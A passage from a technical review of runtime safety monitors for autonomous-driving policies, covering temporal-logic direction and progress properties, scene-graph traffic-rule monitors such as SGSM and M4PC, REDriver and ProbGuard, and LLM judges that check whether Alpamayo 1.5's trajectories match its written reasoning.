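Even with the false alarms removed, the property would miss several kinds of wrong turn. It applies only to the commands "left" and "right". Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that LMDrive turned right at a junction where its route went straight on, and the formula places no condition on the plan when the command is to go straight.

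The direction property also compares the command with the plan, not with the car's motion. If the controller follows a good plan badly, the plan's bearing stays correct while the car leaves the route. This may matter for LMDrive in particular, because *LAD-Drive* (2026) reports two engineering bottlenecks in its agent and controller, and fixing them significantly improved its driving.

A monitor should also take the prescribed branch from the route on the map, not from the text instructions that the model receives. Shao and colleagues deliberately included misleading instructions in LMDrive's training data, such as an order to change to the left lane on a single-lane road. LMDrive is supposed to disregard these, so a monitor that used the same text would raise an alarm when the model did the right thing. Other instructions combine several steps, such as a right turn followed by another at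 the next intersection. LMDrive itself predicts when it has completed an instruction, and a mistake in that prediction could leave it following an old step.

#### The stuck property and vacuous satisfaction

A property of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The rule "if it rains, the wipers run" holds throughout a dry month, even if the wipers are broken. Logicians say that a property is vacuously satisfied when it is true only because A is false.

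The stuck property has this weakness because its condition is that the policy applies throttle. When a policy with the inertia problem stays at a green light, the throttle is zero, so the condition is false and the property stays true, with no alarm however long the car stands there. A car pushing against a pole, in contrast, would trigger an alarm after 1.5 seconds.

This makes the log slightly informative. CARLA declares a car blocked after it has stood for 180 seconds, or 3,600 frames. If the car was pushing against something for most of that time, the stuck property should have fired. Assuming the counters worked, any cars that were blocked in the 96 runs probably had little or no throttle, or kept creeping just above 0.1 m/s. The log doesn't show whether any were.

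Li and colleagues could have narrowed down these explanations by counting the frames in which each condition was true. If the condition "outside the junction with a turn command" was never true, the direction property was never tested. If it was true in thousands of frames without an alarm, the code must differ from the formula.

A second test is to cause the failures deliberately, since a monitor that misses them in a test will also miss them in traffic. An engineer can record a correct left turn, change the command in the recording to "right", and run the monitor on it. For the stuck property, the engineer can hold a car against a barrier in the simulator and, in a separate run, hold the throttle at zero in front of a green light.

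### Better versions of both properties

A better direction check compares branches instead of angles. The map contains a centre line for each way through a junction. The monitor finds the centre line closest to the last waypoint and treats its branch as the planned one. It makes this comparison only when the plan reaches at least six metres into the junction, so a car approaching in a straight line raises no alarm. Let *W* be true when the car is still outside the junction, its plan reaches that far, and the planned branch differs from the one on the route. The property is

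$$\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,\,0.2]}\;\neg W$$

The property requires *W* to be false at least once in every 0.2-second window, so the monitor ignores a mismatch that lasts only a frame or two. It covers routes that go straight on as well as turns. A plan that collapses to a point at a red light doesn't count as a mismatch.

At the chosen depth of six metres, a left turn with a radius of eight metres is about 2.2 metres from the line straight ahead, so a position error of more than about a metre could make the monitor pick the wrong branch. A greater depth would separate the branches better but delay the alarm.

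Whether the alarm comes in time depends on how far ahead the policy plans. If the car has to be able to stop before it enters the junction, the plan must reach at least

$$H = 6 + v(\tau + \rho) + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

metres ahead. Here *v* is the speed, τ is the 0.2 seconds before the alarm, ρ is the time until the brakes respond, and *b* is the braking rate. With ρ at 0.3 seconds and *b* at 4 m/s², a car driving at 4 m/s needs a plan of 10 metres, and one driving at 8 m/s needs 18 metres. For a policy that plans less far ahead, the monitor can still log the wrong turn, but it can't reliably prevent it.

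For progress, the condition should describe the scene and not the policy's output. Let "clear" mean that no red light applies to the car, the lane ahead is free, nobody with priority is about to cross, and there is room beyond the junction. If *s*(*t*) is the car's position along its route at time *t*, the property is

$$\Box\,\big(\Box_{[0,5]}\,\text{clear} \;\Rightarrow\; s(t+5) - s(t) \ge 2\big)$$

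If the way stays clear for five seconds, the car must advance at least two metres in that time. A policy can't satisfy this by releasing the throttle or by creeping at 0.11 m/s, which would move the car only about half a metre. If a pedestrian steps into the road after three seconds, the five seconds start again once the way is clear.

### The properties on an invented drive

Suppose a car drives at 4 m/s and its plan reaches 10 metres ahead. Its route goes left at one junction and straight on at the next. The monitors log their results but don't intervene.

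| Time (s) | Distance to junction | Route command | Light | Last waypoint | Speed (m/s) | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 15 m | Left | Green | 10.0 m ahead | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 3 m | Left | Green | 9.1 m ahead, 2.9 m left | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.25 | 2 m | Left | Green | 8.7 m ahead, 3.7 m left | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 25.0 | 1 m | Straight | Red | At the car | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 30.0 | 1 m | Straight | Turns green | At the car | 0.0 | 0.0 |
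| 35.0 | 1 m | Straight | Green | At the car | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 36.0 | 1 m | Straight | Green | 6.5 m ahead, 3.6 m right | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 36.2 | 1 m | Straight | Green | 6.5 m ahead, 3.6 m right | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At the first junction, the car drives correctly:

1. At 0.0 seconds, the bearing of the last waypoint is zero, so the original direction property raises a false alarm. The branch check doesn't apply yet, because the plan ends five metres before the junction.
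2. At 3.0 seconds, the bearing is just under 18 degrees, so the original property is still false. The plan now reaches seven metres into the junction and lies on the centre line of the left branch, which matches the route.
3. At 3.25 seconds, the bearing is about 23 degrees and the original property holds. It has been false for about three seconds of faultless driving.

At the second junction, the car makes two mistakes:

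4. At 25.0 seconds, it waits at a red light. The original stuck property is vacuously satisfied, and the new progress property requires nothing because the way isn't clear.
5. At 30.0 seconds, the light turns green and the junction is empty. The five seconds begin.
6. At 35.0 seconds, the car hasn't moved, and the progress property raises an alarm. The throttle is still at zero, so the original stuck property remains satisfied.
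7. At 36.0 seconds, the car finally sets off, but it plans a right turn. The original direction property doesn't apply to the command "straight". The branch check finds that the last waypoint lies on the centre line of the right branch, 3.6 metres from the line straight ahead.
8. At 36.2 seconds, the mismatch has lasted 0.2 seconds and the branch check raises an alarm. The car has barely started to move and can easily stop before the junction.

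The original properties produce one false alarm and miss both failures, while the new ones detect both without a false alarm. The drive was invented to expose these differences, so it doesn't show how the new properties would perform in traffic.

If the car in this drive had instead been pressed against a bollard at 30.0 seconds with the throttle at 0.5, the original stuck property would have raised an alarm at 31.5 seconds, well before the progress property. It is worth keeping for this case, and using both properties also helps identify the kind of stall. An alarm from the progress property alone suggests that the policy isn't trying to move, and a fallback controller may be able to get the car moving. If both properties raise alarms, more throttle won't help.

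The new progress property can still be vacuously satisfied, for example if the perception software mistakes a green light for a red one. The way then never counts as clear, and the car can stand indefinitely without an alarm. This is especially likely if the policy and the monitor share perception software, because the error that stops the car also disables the check. One remedy is to add a much longer, unconditional limit, such as 90 seconds without two metres of progress. It would raise false alarms in traffic jams, so the response should be mild, such as a message to remote staff.

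## Monitors built from traffic rules

The direction and stuck properties raised no alarms in 96 runs of LMDrive, but monitors built from Virginia's driving code recorded violations on every route that three other policies drove in CARLA. Some of those alarms revealed dangerous driving, while others came from how engineers had turned the law into formulas.

Traffic law refers to lanes, signs and other vehicles, but a policy's sensors deliver pixels and distances. Toledo and colleagues' Scene Graph Safety Monitor (SGSM) uses a scene graph to connect the two.

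### From a scene to a verdict

SGSM works in five steps:

1. A scene graph generator turns sensor data, or a simulator's records, into a graph. Each car is a node, and an edge labelled "is in" links it to its lane. Another edge links a stop sign to the lane it controls.
2. Short queries turn the graph into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at that moment. The query for *hasStop* collects the lanes the car is in and the lanes that stop signs control, and returns true if the two sets overlap. *isStopped* is true if the car's speed is close to zero.
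3. An engineer combines the propositions into a temporal formula.
4. Before the drive, a program translates the formula into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.
5. During the drive, each new graph moves the automaton one step. If it enters a state from which the formula can never become true again, the monitor reports a violation.

For stop signs, the formula is

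$$\Box\big((\neg\,\text{hasStop} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{hasStop}) \Rightarrow \bigcirc(\text{hasStop}\;\,U\;(\text{isStopped} \vee \Box\,\text{hasStop}))\big)$$

The circle means "at the next sample" and *U* means "until". When a stop sign starts to apply to the car's lane, it must keep applying until the car has stopped, so the car may not pass the sign without stopping. The final □ hasStop covers a recording that ends while the car is still approaching the sign.

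The automaton for this formula has four states. Suppose two cars approach a stop sign and the monitor takes a sample every half second:

| Time (s) | Sign applies | Car A stopped | Car A's state | Car B stopped | Car B's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | No | No | No sign | No | No sign |
| 0.5 | Yes | No | Must stop | No | Must stop |
| 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Has stopped | No | Must stop |
| 1.5 | Yes | No | Has stopped | No | Must stop |
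| 2.0 | No | No | No sign | No | Violation |

Car B can't leave the violation state, even if it stops immediately afterwards.

The formula requires less than the law does. SGSM's developers point out that it doesn't check whether the car stopped at the line or require separate stops for successive signs along one lane. A car that stops in a queue 20 metres back and later rolls over the line therefore passes. The formula can also be too strict, because a 0.3-second stop may fall between two samples.

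### Fifteen monitors on three policies

The developers based nine properties on Virginia's traffic code. Three of the properties contain a threshold, and the developers tried three values for each, which made 15 monitors. They ran the monitors on InterFuser, LAV and the policy of Wu and colleagues, the three top-ranked systems on CARLA's leaderboard in June 2022. Each policy drove ten routes.

The graphs came from the simulator's own records, so they contained no perception errors. They reached 45 metres ahead of the car. Building a graph took 288 milliseconds on average, and checking all the properties took another 67. A car at 29 km/h travels almost three metres in those 355 milliseconds.

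The table shows on how many of its ten routes each policy broke each rule. The monitors recorded only the first violation per route.

| Rule | InterFuser | Wu and colleagues' policy | LAV | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't steer right in the rightmost lane, except in junctions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Within 4 m of the vehicle ahead, don't exceed 5, 10 or 15 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 at each speed |
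| Release the throttle when the gap falls below 4 m | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Don't stop without cause | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Don't occupy several lanes for more than 5 s | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| The same, 10 s | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| The same, 15 s | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Leave a junction within 5 s | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| The same, 10 s | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| The same, 15 s | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Stop at stop signs | 7 | 8 | 7 | 22 |

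The counts for stop signs and the opposing lane point to real failures. InterFuser, for example, steered too little in a right-hand bend and drifted into the opposing lane. LAV cut the corner on a left turn and drove into the median, which counts as off the road in the graph because it belongs to no lane.

All three policies broke the steering rule on every route, probably more because of how the formula is written than because of how they drove. The formula forbids even slight steering to the right when the car is in the rightmost lane. On a road with one lane in each direction, the car is always in that lane, so it breaks the rule whenever it follows a gentle right-hand bend or corrects a small leftward drift.

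None of the three policies broke the rule about speed close to another vehicle, but the rule is too lenient to support the developers' conclusion that all three kept enough distance. It lets a car drive at 15 m/s five metres behind another, whereas the RSS formula with Hasuo's values requires about 21 metres. The monitors also took only two samples a second, so a car driving at 8 m/s could close the last four metres between samples.

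### How thresholds change the counts

The rule against stopping without cause applies when the car is moving, no red light or stop sign controls its lane, and the lane is empty for seven metres ahead. If the last two conditions still hold at the next sample, the car must still be moving.

The policies broke this rule on 17 of 30 routes, and the developers judged nine of the stops unjustifiable. In four other cases, the car had stopped for a stationary vehicle more than seven metres ahead. In the remaining four, a traffic light was just changing from red. So eight of the 17 alarms were questionable, even though the monitor had perfect information about the scene.

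Raising the distance from 7 to 15 metres would probably remove some of the questionable alarms, but the monitor would then miss a car that stops for no reason 12 metres behind moving traffic. At traffic lights, the rule could apply only after the way has been clear for a second or two.

Another gap in this rule, which a different threshold wouldn't fix, is that it can detect a needless stop only at the moment the car stops. If a car stops correctly at a red light and then stays there when the light turns green, the condition "the car is moving" is false at every sample. The rule is then vacuously satisfied, like the stuck property, and never raises an alarm.

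The time limit for junctions has an even larger effect. The developers first chose five seconds because a left turn across a four-lane road takes about that long at 10 mph (16 km/h). When they raised the limit to 10 and then 15 seconds, violations fell from 28 to 11 and then to 6. The policy of Wu and colleagues fails on eight of ten routes with the five-second limit but passes on all of them with the ten-second limit, probably because it was just crossing slowly.

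InterFuser still exceeded the limit on five routes when the developers allowed 15 seconds. Slow driving alone probably doesn't explain this. InterFuser may have stopped partway across a junction on these routes, as it did in the tests by Li, Sifakis and colleagues.

The law doesn't specify the right limit. Virginia, for instance, forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" but doesn't give a distance. Engineers have to choose a number, and they should report results for several, as SGSM's developers did. The rows for different limits can't be added together, because a car that takes 16 seconds to leave a junction is counted in all three.

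### Tracking individual road users

SGSM's propositions don't record which vehicle made them true. Suppose a self-driving car is too close to a van, changes lanes, and is then briefly too close to another car. The proposition "too close to a vehicle" is true at two samples in a row, so a monitor checking a rule against following too closely raises an alarm, although the self-driving car followed neither vehicle.

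*Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) solves this with variables that refer to the same road user over time. The rule becomes

$$\neg\big(\text{close}(e) \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{close}(e)\big) \quad \text{for every vehicle } e$$

The monitor runs a separate copy of the automaton for each vehicle and starts new copies at every sample. In the example, the copy for the van records one close sample and then a safe distance, so it reports no violation. The copy for the other car has recorded only one close sample so far.

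Monitors need this kind of memory to check right-of-way rules. When two vehicles meet at an intersection and the later one has a stop sign, it must wait until the earlier one has left, so the monitor has to record which vehicle arrived first.

The researchers went through the 207 sections of Virginia's traffic regulations and found 114 that apply to autonomous vehicles. SGSM's language can fully express 87 of them. Adding variables for individual road users raises the number to 110, but the published experiments monitor only eight of the 23 rules that need these variables. The other four sections, such as the ban on reckless driving, are too vague to formalize.

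The same three policies again drove ten routes each. They failed 34 times to yield to a vehicle that had arrived earlier. The policy of Wu and colleagues did so 16 times, LAV 14 times and InterFuser four times. The policy of Wu and colleagues also left an intersection in the wrong lane twice, and LAV did so seven times. The monitor also checked the simulator's other vehicles, which failed to yield 69 times. A car could use such alarms to slow down when another driver goes out of turn.

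Some of the 34 violations may depend on how the monitor defines arrival. In a separate test on a recorded drive, the monitor reported three violations by other vehicles because one vehicle had stopped several metres behind the line. The graph didn't count that vehicle as being at the intersection, so the vehicle lost its place in the order of arrival.

Rules can also conflict. In another recording, an ambulance ran a stop sign ahead of a car that had arrived first. The car correctly gave way, but the monitor reported the ambulance for failing to yield. A separate rule gives emergency vehicles priority, but the monitor does not rank one rule above the other.

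Tracking every vehicle takes time, especially in crowded scenes. When the monitor checked only the policy's own car and ran its properties in parallel, it finished within half a second on 99.63% of samples, not counting the time to build the graph. The slowest sample took 13.46 seconds, long enough for a car at 29 km/h to travel more than 100 metres. These rare delays could occur at busy intersections, where the yielding rules matter most.

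### Scene graphs from cameras

A car on the road can't get the positions of objects from a simulator, so its monitor has to estimate them. *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, by Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues, checked three rules on 199 sequences of real camera images recorded by Waymo. Under one rule, the car must be braking by the second image if anything is within 25 metres for two images in a row while the car drives at 25 mph (40 km/h) or more. The researchers used a fine-tuned vision-language model to estimate the distances and compared the resulting alarms with those from the dataset's exact labels.

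The monitors found 27 of 34 violations and raised four false alarms. In most sequences the car never reached the speed at which the rule applies, so a false alarm was impossible. Across the three rules, the car was fast enough and committed no violation in only about 27 cases, which makes the false-alarm rate about 15%. The rate per rule is only about 1% if the sequences where the car was too slow are included.

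The rules also contain no information about lanes, so they can require the car to brake for a vehicle parked at the roadside. Many of the 34 violations may therefore have been safe driving.

*Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, describes a monitor that also changes what the car does. The system, Monitoring for Property Compliance (M4PC), uses UniAD, a camera-based driving network, to detect road users and lanes, and builds a scene graph from these detections. Each rule pairs a condition on the graph with a permitted range for the car's acceleration, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

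For example, if something is in the lane within ten metres ahead, the acceleration must be between −1 and −0.25. If the policy outputs 0.5, M4PC changes it to −0.25, the nearest permitted value, but it leaves an output of −0.6 unchanged. When several rules apply at once, the output must be within all their ranges, so developers must first check that the rules don't contradict each other.

In tests of M4PC, InterFuser (the policy of Wu and colleagues) and Pylot (a modular system) each drove ten CARLA routes five times. The table lists average infractions per route.

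| System | Monitor | Driving score | Stop signs run | Red lights run | Vehicle collisions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' policy | None | 76.9 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | M4PC, exact data | 87.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| | M4PC, cameras | 80.0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| InterFuser | None | 59.4 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| | M4PC, exact data | 69.7 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
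| | M4PC, cameras | 60.1 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Pylot | None | 69.0 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| | M4PC, exact data | 80.5 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| | M4PC, cameras | 75.4 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for the camera-based graphs. Using them cut stop-sign violations by the policy of Wu and colleagues by about four fifths. They barely reduced red-light violations, but Toledo and colleagues attribute this to UniAD's difficulty in detecting distant traffic lights. With exact data instead of camera-based graphs, InterFuser's red-light violations fell by 90%.

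The driving scores vary so much between runs that the gains with cameras could be due to chance. The largest gain, 6.4 points for Pylot, is slightly more than one standard error of the difference, if we treat the 50 runs per version as independent.

The policy of Wu and colleagues also hit more vehicles when the monitor used cameras than when there was no monitor. Perception errors seem more likely to be the cause than the lack of rules against collisions, which Toledo and colleagues deliberately left out for this policy and which they say explains the increase. The monitor with exact data used the same rules, and the policy had the fewest collisions with it. The averages correspond to only 11 collisions with cameras, five without a monitor and two with exact data, so chance may also have played a part.

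One of M4PC's rules for this policy is risky. If the car has stopped at a stop sign and its lane is clear for seven metres, M4PC sets the acceleration to 0.75. The rule doesn't check for cross traffic, so it could override a policy that is correctly waiting for a car to pass.

M4PC can also prevent a collision but leave the car stuck. With exact data, InterFuser was blocked on about 13 of 50 runs with the monitor and on none without it. Toledo and colleagues explain that something was stuck in front of the car and M4PC kept the car from moving, whereas InterFuser alone would have driven into the obstacle. They regard this as a sign of safety and leave the solution to the planner. Stopping is better than hitting the obstacle, but a monitor that only limits acceleration can't find a way around it.

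### Repairing a plan before the car follows it

SGSM reports that a car has run a stop sign only after it has done so. A monitor can check earlier by using the planned trajectory. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checks the trajectories planned by Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system, against Chinese traffic law. It sits between Apollo's planner and controller, and combines the planned trajectory with Apollo's predictions for traffic lights and other road users.

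REDriver calculates a *robustness* value, which measures how far the plan is from breaking a rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan's top speed is 85 km/h, the robustness is 5. A value of zero or less counts as a violation. REDriver changes the plan when robustness falls below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold makes the car more cautious.

In one example from the paper, a car approaches a light that is about to turn red. The rule says that a car within two metres of the stop line at a red light must slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds, unless it is turning right. The plan would take the car over the line:

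| Time (s) | Predicted light | Distance to stop line (m) | Robustness up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 44.00 | 42.00 |
| 2 | Yellow | 30.66 | 28.66 |
| 4 | Yellow | 19.17 | 17.17 |
| 6 | Yellow | 8.15 | 6.15 |
| 8 | Red | −0.75 | 0 |

With a threshold of 10, REDriver acts on the plan for second 6, the first point where robustness is below the threshold. It calculates how strongly each variable affects robustness at that point. The distance to the stop line has a gradient of 0.5, and the car's speed has a gradient near zero. To raise robustness from 6.15 to 10, REDriver moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. A final check covers commands that aren't part of the trajectory, such as switching on the fog lights.

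This repair doesn't produce a sensible plan by itself. REDriver leaves the position for second 8 unchanged, so the car would have to cover 16.6 metres instead of 8.9 in the last two seconds, and would still cross the line. The repair can work only if the car slows down at first and REDriver also corrects later plans. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the links between variables, because modelling them would amount to rebuilding the planner.

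The REDriver paper reports that the monitor significantly reduced traffic-rule violations in scenarios designed to provoke them, with negligible delay. REDriver works by repairing a planned trajectory, so it could not repair the output of a policy that produces only steering, throttle and brake commands.

### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn even earlier by using recorded drives to estimate what is likely to happen next. It describes each moment by a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "red light ahead" and "vehicle stopped", and counts how often each combination is followed by each other combination. If one combination occurred 200 times and was followed by a collision 20 times, the estimated probability of that step is 10%. The resulting model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the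 current one.

During a drive, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the car will never break the rule, and raises an alarm if that probability falls below a threshold. In Apollo, an alarm can prompt the planner to choose a safer action.

One of its rules is a bounded progress property, which requires the car to exceed a speed of 0.5 within ten seconds when the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian has priority. Unlike the stuck property tested on LMDrive, this rule doesn't depend on the throttle, so a car that stays stopped at a green light breaks it. But the ten-second limit still applies if the situation changes. If a pedestrian steps out after three seconds and takes eight to cross, the car breaks the rule even though it is right to wait.

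Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured how many seconds before a violation each system raised an alarm in seven Apollo scenarios. ProbGuard's threshold is a probability of staying safe, and REDriver's is a robustness value. A higher threshold is stricter for both, but the two scales aren't comparable.

| Rule broken | ProbGuard, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | REDriver, 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
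| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Stop close to a red light (scenario 2) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Stop close to a red light (scenario 4) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Stop close to a red light (scenario 5) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| No collision (scenario 3) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| No collision (scenario 6) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
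| Give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard usually warns earlier, but the averages hide large differences between scenarios. The ProbGuard paper reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms, which fits the 0.3 column. At that threshold, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A car travelling at 8 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, so those warnings would be too late.

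The longest warnings raise a different doubt, because a car at 29 km/h travels more than 300 metres in 38.66 seconds. An alarm that early can hardly be a response to the vehicle the car later hits. The researchers chose scenarios that lead to violations and trained each model on only 30 recordings of its own scenario, so ProbGuard may have learned how a particular scenario tends to end. Testing it on scenarios absent from its training data would show how much of the warning time remains.

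### What each set of properties misses

A set of properties taken from traffic rules covers different failures from a set built around wrong turns and stalls:

| Failure | Traffic-rule monitors | Direction, stuck and progress checks |
|---|---|---|
| Running a stop sign | Detect it | Miss it |
| Failing to yield to an earlier arrival | Detect it if they track individual vehicles | Miss it |
| Entering the opposing lane while turning | Detect it | Miss it if the plan leads to the right branch |
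| Turning legally into the wrong branch | Miss it | The branch check detects it |
| Stopping on a clear road | Detect it as the car stops | The progress property detects it after five seconds |
| Staying at a light that has turned green | Detect it only with a time limit for setting off | The progress property detects it |
| Pushing against a vehicle ahead | SGSM's stopping rule treats the vehicle as a cause for stopping | The stuck property detects it |

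Which gaps matter depends on the policy. InterFuser, LAV and the policy of Wu and colleagues ran stop signs on 22 of 30 routes, and neither a direction check nor a progress check would have detected this. LMDrive deviated from about half of its test routes, and a monitor that checked only traffic law could have missed every wrong turn that was legal.

Before SGSM could control a car, its steering rule would have to go or tolerate small corrections, because it fired on every route.

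Adding the route to the scene graph could close the largest gap in the traffic rules. *Scene Flow Specifications* already has a rule that compares the lane in which a car enters an intersection with the lane in which it leaves. If an engineer replaced the expected exit lane with the one on the planned route, the same kind of automaton would detect wrong turns. It would detect them only after the car had left the intersection, so it would suit logging and replanning. The monitor would still need the branch check to stop a wrong turn before it begins.

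## Checking plans against stated reasoning, and learned failure detectors

Monitors with written rules need an engineer to decide in advance what the car must or must not do. Two other approaches avoid this. If a policy outputs its reasoning as text, a monitor can treat that text as the specification and check whether the planned trajectory follows it. A learned failure detector is trained on recordings to recognize normal driving or failing plans.

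### Written reasoning as a specification

Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA from NVIDIA, writes a short explanation before each plan, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how a second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into acceleration and curvature values, which give the trajectory. This network uses the language model's internal representations of the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. In training, separate objectives compare the text with a reference text and the trajectory with recorded driving. Neither objective requires the text and trajectory to agree, so the plan can contradict the explanation.

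Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, measured how often this happens. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 texts, each paired with a 6.4-second trajectory. They first judged each text without looking at its trajectory. They counted a text as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave reasons that fit the manoeuvre.

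Only 100 of the 150 texts met all three conditions. Of the other 50, 43 made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent, with some failing in two ways. In one case, the model planned to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reliability varied with the content of the text, and some texts belong in several rows:

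| Content of the text | Reliable texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Lanes or lane markings as a reason | 44 of 82 | 54% |
| Looking for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| The route as a reason | 11 of 25 | 44% |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Speeding up to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

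The figure for routes suggests that the check would miss some wrong turns. If the model writes "turn right" when the route goes left, a plan that turns right passes. However, the prompt was the same throughout the experiments, so the model may have had little information about its route. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model follows instructions. Other VLAs, such as LMDrive, often fail to follow them.

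### Plans that contradict the text

In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable text, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched their text (3%). The numbers are small, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 14–46% and 1–9%, don't overlap. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning sign, although 19 of the 26 contradictory plans were safe.

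Even a perfect consistency monitor would miss the two unsafe plans that matched their reasoning. Yu and colleagues also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes for unsafe plans with reliable text and found 15, five of which matched the text. One likely reason an unsafe plan can match is that the text leaves out details. For example, "Slow down for the vehicle ahead" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so a plan can match it and still brake too late.

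The monitors also had an advantage they wouldn't have on the road, because people had already removed the unreliable texts. Eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set of 150 pairs were among the 50 pairs left out of the test. If the model wrongly describes a red light as green and plans to drive on, the text and the plan agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

The text may also have little to do with how the model chose its plan. Yu and colleagues cite an evaluation, VLADriveBench, which found that reasoning influences actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in ORION, another VLA. For a model like ORION, a contradiction would probably be weaker evidence of a bad plan.

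### Why curved roads mislead a judge

The researchers automated the check with an AI model that reads the text and the trajectory and scores how well they agree from 1 to 5. The monitor raises an alarm at a score of 1 or 2.

In the simpler version, the judge received raw waypoints, measured from the car's initial position and heading. On a bend, these waypoints move sideways even if the car stays in the middle of its lane. After *s* metres on a bend of radius *R*, the car is about *s*²/(2*R*) metres to the side of its original heading. After 50 metres on a gentle bend of radius 200 metres, that is 6.25 metres, nearly two lane widths. A judge given only the waypoints can easily misclassify this as a lane change.

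In one case, the judge wrongly reported a contradiction between Alpamayo's stated plan to "nudge left" around a trash bin and its trajectory, which ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading. The trajectory ended to the right because the lane curved that way. Relative to the lane centre, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of it to 0.54 metres left.

The lane-aware version gives the judge this second measurement. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map, measures the trajectory's sideways offset *e*<sub>*k*</sub> from each route at every waypoint *k*, and selects the route with the smallest sum of squared offsets:

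$$\text{best-fit route} = \arg\min_{j} \sum_k e_{k,j}^2$$

The judge then receives the offsets from that route and the raw waypoints. Yu and colleagues compared the two versions using *F*<sub>1</sub>, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of contradictions found) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Each cell lists the contradictions found out of 26, the false alarms out of 74 consistent plans, and *F*<sub>1</sub>.

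| Judge | Raw waypoints | With lane-relative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 found, 28 false, 0.58 | 23 found, 16 false, 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 found, 16 false, 0.62 | 21 found, 7 false, 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 found, 15 false, 0.61 | 21 found, 4 false, 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 found, 28 false, 0.56 | 23 found, 22 false, 0.65 |

Lane-relative evidence raised *F*<sub>1</sub> from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, mainly by reducing false alarms. The small Qwen model with this evidence did better than the much stronger Opus 5.5 without it. The lane-aware prompt also had different examples and scoring instructions, so the map data may not account for the whole gain.

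Some remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. Qwen rejected a plan to "stop" because the car was creeping at 0.02–0.06 m/s. It also flagged a plan to "keep distance" because the car sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s. Qwen had no data on the other vehicle, so it couldn't check whether the gap was shrinking.

### False alarms and delays

With lane-relative evidence, every judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans, but also 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones. Even with Opus 5.5 as the judge, only seven of the 25 alarms were for unsafe plans. The map data made no clear difference on the 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, where each judge flagged seven to ten with lane-relative evidence and seven to nine with raw waypoints.

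Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds to check one, during which a car at 29 km/h travels 30 metres. Qwen took 30.5 seconds on the researchers' own hardware. Jev, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of generating text, took 0.10 seconds, but it raised the most false alarms of any judge in the lane-aware version.

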